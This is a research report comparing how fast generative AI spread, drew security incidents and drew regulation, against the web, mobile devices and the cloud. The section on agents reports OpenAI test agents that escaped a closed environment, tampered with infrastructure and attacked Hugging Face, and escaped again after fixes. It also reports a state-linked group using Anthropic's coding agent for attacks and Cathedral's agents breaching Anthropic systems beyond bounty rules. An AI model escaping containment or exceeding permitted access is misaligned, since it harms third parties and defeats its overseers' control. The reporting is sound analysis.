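Generative AI also reached workers sooner than the internet did. In Canada, 28% of private-sector employees had internet access at work in 1999, four years after the start date. That figure includes people who had access but never used it. In the United States, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, three and a half years after its start date, and 40.5% did in the third quarter.

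### Firms after four years

Firm surveys give the opposite result. The closest available comparison is between the web in Canada in 1999 and AI in the United States in October 2026. Both rates are firm-weighted, but the surveys differ in several ways.

| | Web in Canada, 1999 | AI in the United States, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using it | 52.8% | About 25% |
| Time since start date | About 4 years (from 1995) | Almost 4 years (from November 2022) |
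| Firms covered | Private firms, except in construction | Firms with employees, except farms, railroads and religious organizations |
| What counts as use | Using the internet | Using AI in any business function in the last two weeks |
| Technology covered | Internet, including email | AI of every kind, including types older than ChatGPT |
| Response rate | 65% | Around 10% in the last large supplement |

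Some of these differences make AI look less widespread by comparison. A Canadian firm that went online occasionally would probably have counted as a user, while an American firm that last used AI a month ago does not. The American rate also counts the roughly one in ten respondents who answer "don't know" as non-users, and leaving out construction raises the Canadian figure slightly. Other differences make AI look more widespread. Some firms in the American figure used machine learning long before ChatGPT, and with so few firms responding, AI users could easily be overrepresented.

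Two rough corrections raise AI's October figure but leave it well below 52.8%. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of American firms used AI in a business function, while 23% had workers who used it for their tasks. Applying the same ratio to the October figure raises it from 25% to 32%, and leaving out the respondents who don't know raises it to about 35%.

The difference is similar among large American workplaces, and here both figures come from the same country. Of the workplaces with at least 100 employees that Forman and colleagues studied, 81% were online when interviewed between mid-1998 and the end of 2000. In autumn 2026, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI. A workplace is not the same as a firm, and some interviews took place more than five years after the start date, but the web's lead is large.

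### The slope of each curve

Unlike adoption levels, the slope of a logistic curve does not depend on the start date. With a ceiling of 100%, the slope is the yearly change in the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of firms using a technology to firms not using it. In the EU, 17.8% of firms used cloud computing in 2014, so the log-odds were ln(17.8/82.2), or -1.53. By 2025 the share was 52.7% and the log-odds were ln(52.7/47.3), or 0.11. The log-odds rose by 1.64 over 11 years, a slope of 0.15 per year.

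The slope also gives the time a technology would take to spread from 10% to 90% of firms. The log-odds are -2.20 at 10% and 2.20 at 90%, so the time is 4.39 divided by the slope. The table assumes a ceiling of 100% throughout, and its last column uses unrounded slopes.

| Technology and firms | Adoption rate | Log-odds | Years | Slope | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, EU, 2014–2025 | 17.8% to 52.7% | -1.53 to 0.11 | 11 | 0.15 | 29.5 |
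| Mobile broadband, EU, 2010–2011 | 27% to 47% | -0.99 to -0.12 | 1 | 0.87 | 5.0 |
| Web, Canada, 1999–2002 | 52.8% to 75.7% | 0.11 to 1.14 | 3 | 0.34 | 12.9 |
| Web, members of a Canadian small-business federation, 1995–1998 | Under 10.8% to 43% | Under -2.12 to -0.28 | 2.5 | At least 0.73 | At most 6.0 |
| AI, EU, 2021–2025 | 7.7% to 20.0% | -2.48 to -1.39 | 4 | 0.27 | 16.0 |
| AI, EU, 2023–2025 | 8.1% to 20.0% | -2.43 to -1.39 | 2 | 0.52 | 8.4 |
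| AI, United States, November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | -1.56 to -1.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 8.7 |

AI has clearly spread through firms faster than cloud computing. Since 2023, the share of firms using AI has risen at more than three times the cloud's pace, and AI was also faster at similar levels of adoption. In Eurostat's older series, which included British firms, cloud use took four years to rise from 19% to 26%. AI use among American firms made nearly the same rise in 46 weeks.

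Whether AI has spread faster than the web depends on which part of the web's adoption curve is used for comparison. AI's slope of about 0.50 is steeper than the web's 0.34, but by 1999 more than half of Canadian firms were already online and the web's growth was slowing. The federation's figures come from the web's early years, when adoption was closer to AI's current level, and they give a slope of at least 0.73. However, they cover only business owners who had joined an association, and these owners were more often online than others. This affects the level of adoption more than the slope, although it could affect both.

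The slope of AI adoption is uncertain too. In the American data it was about 0.35 in the first 16 weeks of the current series and 0.59 in the next 30. Under the Census Bureau's older, narrower question, adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in the autumn of 2025, a slope of 0.53. The two questions give similar slopes overall, which is some evidence that the long-run figure is close to 0.5.

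A lower ceiling would make AI's slope steeper. If AI eventually reaches only half of American firms, the slope is 0.69. The web's early slope is 0.76, assuming a ceiling of 90%, which fits what happened in Canada. AI's slope would match that only if its ceiling were about 44%, roughly half the web's.

The figures also mix generative AI with older kinds, so they understate how fast generative AI spread. If none of the 8.1% of firms using AI in 2023 used generative AI, and every firm that adopted AI after that did, generative AI would have gone from 5.4% of firms in 2024 to 11.9% in 2025. That is a slope of 0.86, slightly steeper than the web's early slope. These assumptions are crude, since some firms used ChatGPT by early 2023 and some of the newer adopters bought other kinds of AI. On this evidence, generative AI could have spread through firms somewhat faster or somewhat slower than the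 early web.

Mobile broadband has the steepest slope in the table, but its data cover a single year. The share of EU firms that gave staff connected portable devices had a slope of only 0.12 from 2012 to 2019. Both series are too weak to show whether mobile devices spread faster or slower than AI.

The last column of the table expresses speed and is not a forecast. The web's early slope implied a climb from 10% to 90% in six years, but Canadian firms took about 18 years to go from around 10% in 1995 to 89% in 2013, because very small firms were slow to adopt it. The eight or nine years implied for AI will probably be too short for the same reason.

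Generative AI reached a third of workers in about two years, which the internet had not done in four, but it has since grown more slowly than internet access did at a similar level. Generative AI use at work in the United States had a slope of 0.29 from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, or 0.16 including the drop in the following quarter. Internet access among Canadian employees, which rose from 28% to 52% between 1999 and 2002, had a slope of 0.34.

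### Where the count starts

The choice of start date can greatly affect how fast a technology seems to have spread. Bick and colleagues note that three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, went on sale in 1977. Measured from that year, PCs took seven years to reach a quarter of workers, and generative AI spread much faster at work even in the economists' original figures. They preferred 1981, when the IBM PC came out, because it was the first computer to sell more than a million units. They also relied partly on ChatGPT's answers about when each technology had its first mass-market product.

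An earlier start date for generative AI would nearly erase its lead over the internet. OpenAI released GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2020. From then, generative AI took about six years to reach 62% of American adults, while the internet took seven to reach 60%. This comparison is probably unfair to generative AI. GPT-3 was mainly a tool for programmers, and universities had used the internet for many years before 1995, so an earlier start date for one technology calls for an earlier one for the other.

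No single start date works for the AI figures for firms, because they include machine learning that some firms adopted before generative AI existed. Counting from November 2022 for the 25% figure for American firms makes AI's spread look faster than it was. Similarly, counting the web's spread from 1995 leaves out the earlier spread of office computers.

### Why people moved faster than firms

Bick and colleagues think cost explains much of why generative AI spread so quickly outside work. PCs were expensive in the 1980s, and using the internet in the 1990s required a modem and a subscription. Many generative AI products are free, and people can use them on devices they already own.

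The difference between home and work supports this. Generative AI was far ahead of the PC at home, where people had to buy a PC themselves, but in the first estimates the two were almost level at work, where the employer paid. The economists point out, however, that a low price also makes adoption weaker evidence of value. A worker will try something free even if it helps only a little, so equal adoption rates do not mean that generative AI is as useful as the PC was.

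Existing equipment made generative AI easy to adopt, but it had also made the web easy for firms to adopt, since most already had a computer. Giving every employee web access cost much more because each one needed a connected computer, which helps explain why the web reached firms much sooner than it reached their workers. Most office workers now have a browser at work, so they can start using a chatbot without waiting for the firm.

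Generative AI also arrived as a consumer product, which employees could bring to work. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, who saw the same thing in the early 2010s. Frustrated employees signed up for Box in a browser and brought it into their organizations, often without the IT department's involvement for perhaps the first couple of years. The economists suggest this may be why individuals have adopted generative AI faster than firms have officially.

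Apart from price, the web had an advantage over AI because email became more useful to a firm as its customers and suppliers got it. A chatbot is just as useful to a firm if none of its customers has one. Firms also had few reasons to forbid email, whereas many worry about confidentiality when using AI. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers use generative AI less than expected for the kind of work they do, and suggest that compliance rules and data privacy may be part of the reason.

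The smaller education gap for generative AI is another sign that it is easy to take up. In Watanabe's sixteen countries, the median gap in use between people with high and low levels of education was 28.6 percentage points for generative AI, compared with 56.4 points for the internet when it had a similar level of use. These simple differences between groups do not show that education itself mattered less, but they fit the idea that someone who already owns a phone needs little else to start using generative AI.

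### Access and depth of use

The strongest claims about speed are based on counts of users. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI differs from earlier technologies in its "unprecedented adoption speed". They cite a Gallup survey in which 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. They write that electricity took over 30 years to spread from cities to farm households, and that the PC took about 20 years to reach most American homes. They attribute AI's speed to its usefulness, its ability to run on existing digital infrastructure and the ease of typing or speaking to it.

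Their historical examples are weaker than they look. Farms could not get electricity until somebody built lines to them, so the 30 years include time spent building those lines. The PC figure counts homes, while the AI figure counts employees. Their statement that the internet took around five years to spread as far as AI did in two relies on Bick and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence. Anthropic also sells AI to businesses. The claim may still be right about people, but this evidence does not support the same claim about firms.

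Other evidence for AI's speed has even less to do with firms. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Those users were mostly individuals trying a free website. *The Traditional Technology Adoption Curve Doesn't Work for AI* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, contrasts decades of progress in medical imaging with a list of AI models released months apart. Release dates show how fast suppliers improve a product, but firms may not use the new models.

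The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree that AI has spread unusually fast. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish access to a technology from its diffusion, which happens as people and organizations change how they work. They object that comparing generative AI's adoption with the PC's ignores the hours people spend using each and the high price of a PC (quoted in oliviahelens's critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*). By a different measure, they think generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares the 40% of American adults who use generative AI with the share of work hours that involve it, which he puts at 0.5 to 3.5%.

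More recent estimates of those hours are higher. In *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025) asked workers how many days they had used generative AI in the previous week, and for how long each day. Workers chose from broad bands, such as 15 minutes to one hour, so the result is also a range, from 2.0% to 8.1% of all work hours. In a 40-hour week, that is 48 minutes to a little over three hours per worker, averaged over users and non-users. Not all of the increase since Narayanan's figure comes from growth in use, because the economists also raised their estimate for late 2024 from 1–5% to 1–7%.

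Nobody knows whether early PC users spent more of their time on the technology, because the 1984 questions that the economists copied covered only whether people used a computer. A secretary with a word processor may well have used it for most of the day, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right. But hours will become a worse measure as AI agents spread, because an agent can work for an hour on a request that took its user a minute to type.

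The evidence on results so far supports the sceptics. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 and found that 51.8% had used generative AI for work. Those who had used it in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time on average, but about half of them saved almost none. The correlation between the time workers saved and the change in their output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers used most of the saved time to work at a slower pace. Workers estimated their own output, which makes a weak relationship harder to detect, but even a modest one should have produced a higher correlation.

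People who expect rapid change can reasonably reply that history suggests a lag like this even for a technology that later transforms the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out this argument, noting that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably. The absence of large effects after four years therefore fits both a technology that will matter greatly and one that won't. The paper also lists what people who expect slower change think will cause delay, including regulatory approval, liability and the work of reorganizing companies.

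There are also reasons to expect use to deepen. Bick and colleagues found that workers with more experience of generative AI use it for more tasks, and that people who use it in one part of their job are more likely to use it in others. They suggest that people only have to learn to use it once, after which each new use takes little effort. If so, today's many light users could use it for more tasks without any rise in the adoption rate. There is plenty of room for this, because in their data no more than 70% of the workers who do any given task use generative AI for it. Chatterji and colleagues likewise describe adoption as only the beginning of deployment, with firms still learning where to use the technology.

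### Decades of slow spread

Research on hiring by Kalyani and colleagues seems to show that new technologies spread slowly. They searched American patents for phrases that did not exist before 1970 and kept those that Wikipedia links to a technology, which left 1,286 technologies. They then found 51 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mention these technologies, and measured how unevenly the jobs were spread across 917 urban areas. The unevenness fell by 18.5% in the first ten years after a technology emerged. At that pace it would take about 54 years to disappear.

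This measures where employers hire people to work with a technology, which shows little about how soon firms start using one. A company can rent email from a cloud provider without advertising a job that mentions the cloud. Cloud computing and smartphones, among the technologies that executives in the study mentioned most often to investors, were both in common use at work by the end of the period. Much of the spread came from lower-skilled jobs that use a technology, while research, development and production stayed near the places that pioneered it. The economists acknowledge that the advertisements also leave out technologies so ordinary that employers no longer mention them. Their finding is a good reason to expect AI's effects on regional employment to take decades, but it gives little reason to doubt that firms can adopt AI within a few years.

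The longest historical record shows that new technologies have been reaching countries faster for two centuries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. The average was 45 years after invention, and newer technologies took less time. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and finds an average of 41 years and a continuing decline. Generative AI's quick arrival fits this long trend. However, these averages cannot be compared directly with the two years or so that generative AI took to reach 40% of American adults, because the studies count from invention and not from the first mass-market product.

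Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. Early data on AI resemble this pattern. Less than three years after ChatGPT's release, Appel and colleagues found conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in more than 150 countries. Singapore's share of those conversations was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while Nigeria's was 0.2 times its share.

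## How soon security incidents followed

The web had its first attack to reach at least 100 organizations about four years after the internet opened to business. Mobile devices had theirs eight years after the first iPhone, cloud computing 14 years after Amazon opened its cloud service, and generative AI under three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Generative AI's lag is the shortest, but it is based on a single case that could also count as a cloud incident. A short lag doesn't prove that a technology is more dangerous, because attacks now become public sooner and a popular technology gives attackers more targets.

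### Which incidents count

The comparison uses three markers for each wave. The first is the earliest well-documented attack on the technology as firms or their staff used it. The second is the earliest attack to reach at least 100 organizations. The third is the earliest attack to cost its victims at least $100 million in total, according to the victims or an outside estimate.

An incident's date is the month the public learned of it. An incident counts only if outsiders attacked the technology itself without permission, which excludes researchers' demonstrations, employees' mistakes and attacks that used the technology only to attack other systems. The starting points are the retirement of NSFNET for the web, the first iPhone for mobile devices, Amazon's first storage service for the cloud, and ChatGPT for generative AI.

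| Wave and start date | First attack on business use | First attack to reach 100 organizations | First loss of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, April 1995 | Panix, September 1996 (1.4 years) | Melissa, March 1999 (3.9 years) | ILOVEYOU, May 2000 (5.0 years) |
| Mobile devices, June 2007 | DroidDream, March 2011 (3.8 years) | XcodeGhost, September 2015 (8.3 years) | None identified |
| Cloud, March 2006 | Twitter, July 2009 (3.3 years) | Blackbaud, July 2020 (14.3 years) | Capital One, July 2019 (13.3 years) |
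| Generative AI, November 2022 | Rented language models, May 2024 (1.5 years) | Salesloft Drift, August 2025 (2.8 years) | None identified |

Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed or left little trace, so the true lags could be shorter than these.

### The web, phones and the cloud

In September 1996, attackers disabled the mail, news and web servers of Panix, an internet provider in New York. Intruders defaced the websites of the US Department of Justice and the CIA at about the same time, but those were not businesses. The email worm Melissa overloaded mail servers at more than 300 companies and government agencies, and outside estimates of the cost of ILOVEYOU, another email worm, ran to billions of dollars. Both worms belong in the table because the adoption figures for the web include email. If only attacks on web servers counted, the second and third lags would be about six years,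 since the worms Code Red and Nimda did their damage in the second half of 2001.

DroidDream reached about 260,000 Android phones, but no affected business is known by name. Some of those phones must have held work email, since about two thirds of the smartphone owners in Ovum's 2013 survey used their phones for work. XcodeGhost infected apps in Apple's App Store, and the security company FireEye later found traces of it on the networks of 210 companies. The Cabir worm spread among Nokia phones in 2004, three years before the iPhone came out. Counting it would give a negative lag or require an earlier start date, which would lengthen all the other lags.

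No attack on phones alone seems to have cost firms $100 million. Criminals do call or text employees to talk them into handing over access, but incident records class these cases as social engineering rather than as phone attacks.

The first cloud case, in 2009, involved internal documents that Twitter kept in Google's online office software. In June 2014, an intruder got into the cloud account of Code Spaces, which stored other firms' program code, and deleted most of its data and backups. The company then closed. In 2019, an intruder reached Capital One's data on about 106 million people, and the bank expected the incident to cost it $100 million to $150 million that year. A 2020 incident at Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software to charities and universities, affected more than 13,000 customers. In 2024, intruders reached data that companies kept with the cloud provider Snowflake,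 and investigators sent warnings to about 165 of its customers.

The cloud's second lag depends heavily on the threshold. In 2011, intruders took customer email lists from about 50 clients of Epsilon, a company that sends marketing emails for other firms. If the threshold were 50 organizations instead of 100, and Epsilon's service counted as cloud computing, the lag would be five years instead of 14.

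### Generative AI

The first generative AI entry is a modest incident that the security company Sysdig described in May 2024. Intruders had used language models that firms rented through their cloud accounts, leaving the firms to pay. The second entry is much larger. In August 2025, intruders used the connections of Drift, a chatbot for company websites sold by Salesloft, to reach customer records at more than 700 organizations.

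The Drift case could just as well be classed as a cloud incident. The intruders reached data that firms had connected to an AI product, but they did not manipulate a language model, and Drift had sold chatbots before ChatGPT existed. If the case were reclassified, no equally clear case could replace it in the table. It does fit a wider pattern, however. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes the cases that Google's incident response business, Mandiant, investigated in 2025, describes intruders who break into a software supplier and use what they find there to enter its customers' systems.

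Several better-known AI cases fall outside the rule. In the spring of 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, Samsung employees pasted confidential program code into it. This was a mistake by staff, with no outside attacker. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant for office software that researchers disclosed in June 2025, could have exposed a firm's emails and files. Microsoft fixed it and said that it had affected no customers.

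In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that spies it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. The agent did most of the work. The case is important evidence of how attackers operate, but not of how soon adopting AI exposes a firm, because the victims need not have used AI at all.

### Agents that reached other companies' systems

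The 2026 cases fit the rule even less well, because the intruder was either a company's own software or a hired tester. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, describes how agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It discusses agents that tampered with infrastructure, difficult tasks that offered no safe way to stop, and how far OpenAI's safeguards covered internal tests.

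On September 16, OpenAI reported six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Ten days later, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had escaped again the previous weekend, despite upgrades OpenAI had made after the first escape.

If agents are treated as a separate technology, the lag to the Hugging Face incident depends almost entirely on the start date. It is about 2.8 years from November 2023, when OpenAI introduced its first custom agents, but 14 months from June 2025, when ChatGPT gained support for the Model Context Protocol. The agents were being tested at a laboratory that pushes them to their limits, so neither figure describes ordinary business use.

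In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that the agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offer details and internal chats about advanced models (*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, 2026). They also reached some business contacts and basic account records of customers and partners. Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the models themselves.

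Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, though Anthropic says Cathedral broke some of the rules. The 12-hour figure may also make the agents look faster than they were, because Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other suppliers' products. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. A criminal might have done more damage in those hours, but might also have been caught.

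### Why a short lag need not mean more danger

A technology with more adopters will have its first serious incident sooner, even if each adopter runs the same risk. Suppose a firm using either of two technologies suffers a serious incident once in 100,000 years on average. If 10,000 firms use the first technology, the average wait for the first incident is ten years. If 100,000 firms use the second, the wait is one year. Judged by these waits, the second technology would look ten times as dangerous, although the only difference is its number of users.

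One way to allow for this is to compare how widely firms used each technology when it had its first incident affecting 100 organizations. When Melissa struck in 1999, 53% of Canadian firms were online. In 2012, 48% of EU firms supplied connected mobile devices, and 68% did in 2019, so the share was probably between the two at the time of XcodeGhost. Between 26% and 45% of EU firms used the cloud when Blackbaud's incident became public. Only 20% of EU firms used AI of any kind when intruders used Drift's connections.

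On this measure, too, generative AI's incident came early. This is the comparison's best evidence of a higher risk per adopter, but it is weak. It depends on counting Drift, and it would disappear if Epsilon were counted, because less than a fifth of EU firms used the cloud in 2011. Another explanation has little to do with AI: firms now connect many of their systems to the same few suppliers, so one break-in can reach hundreds of firms. A chatbot maker with 700 connected customers is dangerous largely because of those connections. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which covers the company's yearly study of data breaches, third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, and such breaches had risen by 60% in a year.

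Better detection also shortens lags. Kutscher reports that the victim's own staff were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. More people are watching as well. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) counts 79 different sources that were each first to report attackers using at least one software flaw in the first half of 2026. Panix had no such network of observers in 1996, and the public list of software flaws, CVE, began only in 1999. The law now also requires many firms to report breaches.

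Companies can also change how much they reveal. Fried and Sabin note that OpenAI set up a new internal process for reporting safety problems when it disclosed its six incidents. If the process works, the number of known incidents should rise even if OpenAI's agents behave no worse than before.

Counting demonstrated attacks as incidents would distort the comparison further. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates the first direct prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model ignore its instructions, to 2022, and the first attacks on groups of cooperating agents to 2025. By that standard, generative AI's incident lag is zero. Researchers now look for weaknesses in a new product from its first day and publish what they find, which was much less common in 1995.

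The table's last column may understate the harm from generative AI. Large losses can take years to add up, as lawsuits and fines follow the original breach, so the cell may be empty because the technology is new. Firms also keep many incidents secret. The first two columns, however, may overstate how early trouble began.

### Counting incidents per user

No public dataset counts security incidents per adopter for all four technologies, and Verizon's breach totals can't substitute for one. Verizon analyzed more than 22,000 breaches for its 2026 report, its most ever, but the full *2026 DBIR* (2026) attributes part of the growth to more contributors and to bulk collection of data on extortion and espionage campaigns. Dividing the number of breaches by the number of firms using a technology would therefore measure Verizon's data collection as much as the risk of a breach.

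Verizon's summary allows a crude calculation for generative AI. It covers cases in which employees leaked sensitive data without meaning harm, as detected by software that watches for such data leaving a company. Unapproved use of AI made up four times as large a share of these cases in 2025 as in the year before, while the share of employees who regularly used AI on company devices tripled, from 15% to 45%. If the total number of cases had stayed the same, AI cases per regular user would have risen by a third. The total probably changed, and most of these policy violations probably did no damage, but the calculation suggests that most of the rise came from there being more users.

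Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) misleadingly describes the 45% as employees using unapproved AI. The summary says the figure covers regular users of any AI, authorized or not.

Another rough measure is the number of software flaws that attackers have used against real systems. VulnCheck found the first evidence of such use for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. Garrity counts 28 of them, under 6%, in AI products, including agents, tools for building models and software for automating work. A third of the 495 were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites. Three decades after the web reached businesses, attackers were still exploiting far more new flaws in website software than in AI products, although part of the difference must be because many more firms run a website than run their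 own AI software.

### How intruders get in

Intruders first got into victims' systems through software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 20% a year earlier. They used stolen credentials, such as passwords, in 13%, down from 22%. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that software flaws were the most common way in.

Two details make the change less dramatic. Verizon added a category, pretexting, where an intruder wins an employee's trust with an invented story. Some breaches that would once have counted as stolen credentials moved there, and without the new category the figure for stolen credentials would have been 16%. That figure also covers only the first step of each breach, while intruders used stolen credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method Verizon tracked.

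Mandiant's cases, which involve a different set of victims, give another reason for caution. Software flaws were the most common way in for the sixth year in a row in 2025, at 32%, so the change Verizon reported as historic was not new in Mandiant's data.

AI probably had little to do with the incidents in Verizon's data. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data end in the autumn of 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Attackers did use AI, but mostly for established techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware that Verizon examined used techniques that were rare in earlier malware. Mandiant likewise did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

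### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

Verizon said in a press release that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Measurements of that time differ by hundreds of days.

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the most quoted figures, which come from Google's threat researchers. The average time between a supplier releasing a patch for a flaw and attackers first exploiting that flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and minus seven in 2025. The negative numbers mean that exploitation began before the patch existed. Information Security Buzz reports the averages in between as 44 days, then 32, then five in 2023. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on Europe's product security law, uses another dataset and finds an even steeper fall. Rapid7, a security company, measured how long newly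 published flaws took to enter the list of known exploited flaws kept by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of Luxembourg's computer incident response center, combines several such lists.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's threat researchers | Average, patch to first exploitation | 63 days (2018) | -7 days (2025) |
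| *Certifying Ghosts* | Median, disclosure to first exploit | 771 days (2018) | 0 days (2025–26) |
| Garrity | Median, publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median, publication to CISA's list | 8.5 days | 5.0 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Median, disclosure to evidence of exploitation, where the evidence came later | – | 298 days (all years) |

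Every series with two figures shows a fall, but the fall is partly a result of the method, because the series cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Attackers have had eight years to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2018, and slow cases from that year pull the median up. A flaw disclosed in 2025 that attackers will first exploit in 2028 is not in the data yet, so the recent years contain only quick cases. *Certifying Ghosts* acknowledges that its data lean toward fast exploitation because they leave out flaws that nobody has exploited.

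The recorded exploitation dates are unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced the evidence behind 3,756 of them and found that about two thirds were the day on which a list added the flaw. More than a quarter fell on days when a list added or imported a large batch. CISA's list added 287 flaws on its first day, in November 2021, some of which attackers had been using for years. Other errors make attackers look faster than they are. One list gave 11% of its entries the flaw's publication time as the exploitation date, which would produce a false delay of zero.

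Attackers also exploited flaws before disclosure in earlier years. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study of records from 11 million computers, which found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. Cases this long have a large effect on an average, so a few long-running spying campaigns could push Google's figure below zero.

Measures that use a fixed time window or a simple count are more reliable because they don't depend on what attackers do years later, and they show little acceleration. About 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days, compared with 196 and 194 in the comparable figures for 2024 and 2025. The share of newly exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication was 23.6% in 2024, about 29% in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*) and 23.4% in the first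 half of 2026. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) of Google counted 100 flaws exploited before a patch existed in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

The number of published flaws grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of newly exploited ones grew by 10%. The growth in published flaws may also explain part of the fall in Garrity's median from 120 to 80 days. When there are many more new flaws, more of the exploited ones will be recent, even if attackers work at the same pace.

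So far, AI's effect on this race is visible mainly on the defenders' side. Of 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, about the same proportion as for other flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the large American firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws, in the spring of 2026 with Chinese technology firms that could not use it. The number of flaws the American firms disclosed more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. The share of the American firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

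However, the number of exploited flaws did not change compared with other large firms outside China. A business that relied on the software had about as many attacked flaws to deal with as before, but had to find them among many more flaws. Mosk's results also come from a period when attackers had no general access to the model. Defenders may lose their head start if attackers obtain one equally good at finding flaws.

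## How soon standards and laws followed

Governments and standards bodies responded sooner to generative AI than they had to the web or cloud computing. NIST published general guidance on AI two months after ChatGPT's release. Auditors had a standard for checking firms within 13 months of the release, and binding duties for developers of large models took effect after 2.7 years. Much of the preparation had begun before ChatGPT existed. There is now official guidance specifically for AI agents, but no certifiable standard or law specific to them.

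### Which rules count

The comparison uses three markers for each wave. The first is the earliest official guidance, meaning non-binding advice from a public body. The second is the earliest government purchasing rule or certifiable standard, meaning one that an outside assessor can check a firm or product against. The third is the earliest binding law, dated from the day its duties applied. A rule counts only if it appeared after the technology's start date and has a provision for that technology or for a broader group of technologies that includes it. For agents, only rules written for agents count.

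Without these conditions, some lags would be negative. California's *SB 1386*, in force from July 2003, required businesses to tell Californians when an intruder might have obtained their unencrypted personal data. CSU Bakersfield's *California SB 1386* explains that the law also covered businesses that hold data for others, as cloud providers do. A law covering cloud providers was therefore in force 2.7 years before Amazon opened its first storage service. Regulators also used an older law in the first major action against ChatGPT. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about a month.

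The table covers American and European rules, except that Singapore was early with guidance on agents.

| Wave and start date | First official guidance | First certifiable standard or purchasing rule | First binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, April 1995 | NIST bulletin, May 1996 (1.1 years) | Payment card standard, December 2004 (9.7 years) | US children's online privacy law, April 2000 (5.0 years) |
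| Mobile devices, June 2007 | NIST guide, October 2008 (1.3 years) | US government profile for mobile devices, October 2013 (6.3 years) | Massachusetts data security rules, March 2010 (2.7 years) |
| Cloud, March 2006 | EU cybersecurity agency's risk assessment, November 2009 (3.7 years) | FedRAMP, December 2011 (5.7 years) | EU network security directive, May 2018 (12.2 years) |
| Generative AI, November 2022 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework, January 2023 (0.2 years) | ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023 (1.1 years) | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 (2.7 years) |
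| AI agents, November 2023 or June 2025 | Singapore's framework, January 2026 (2.2 or 0.6 years) | None | None |

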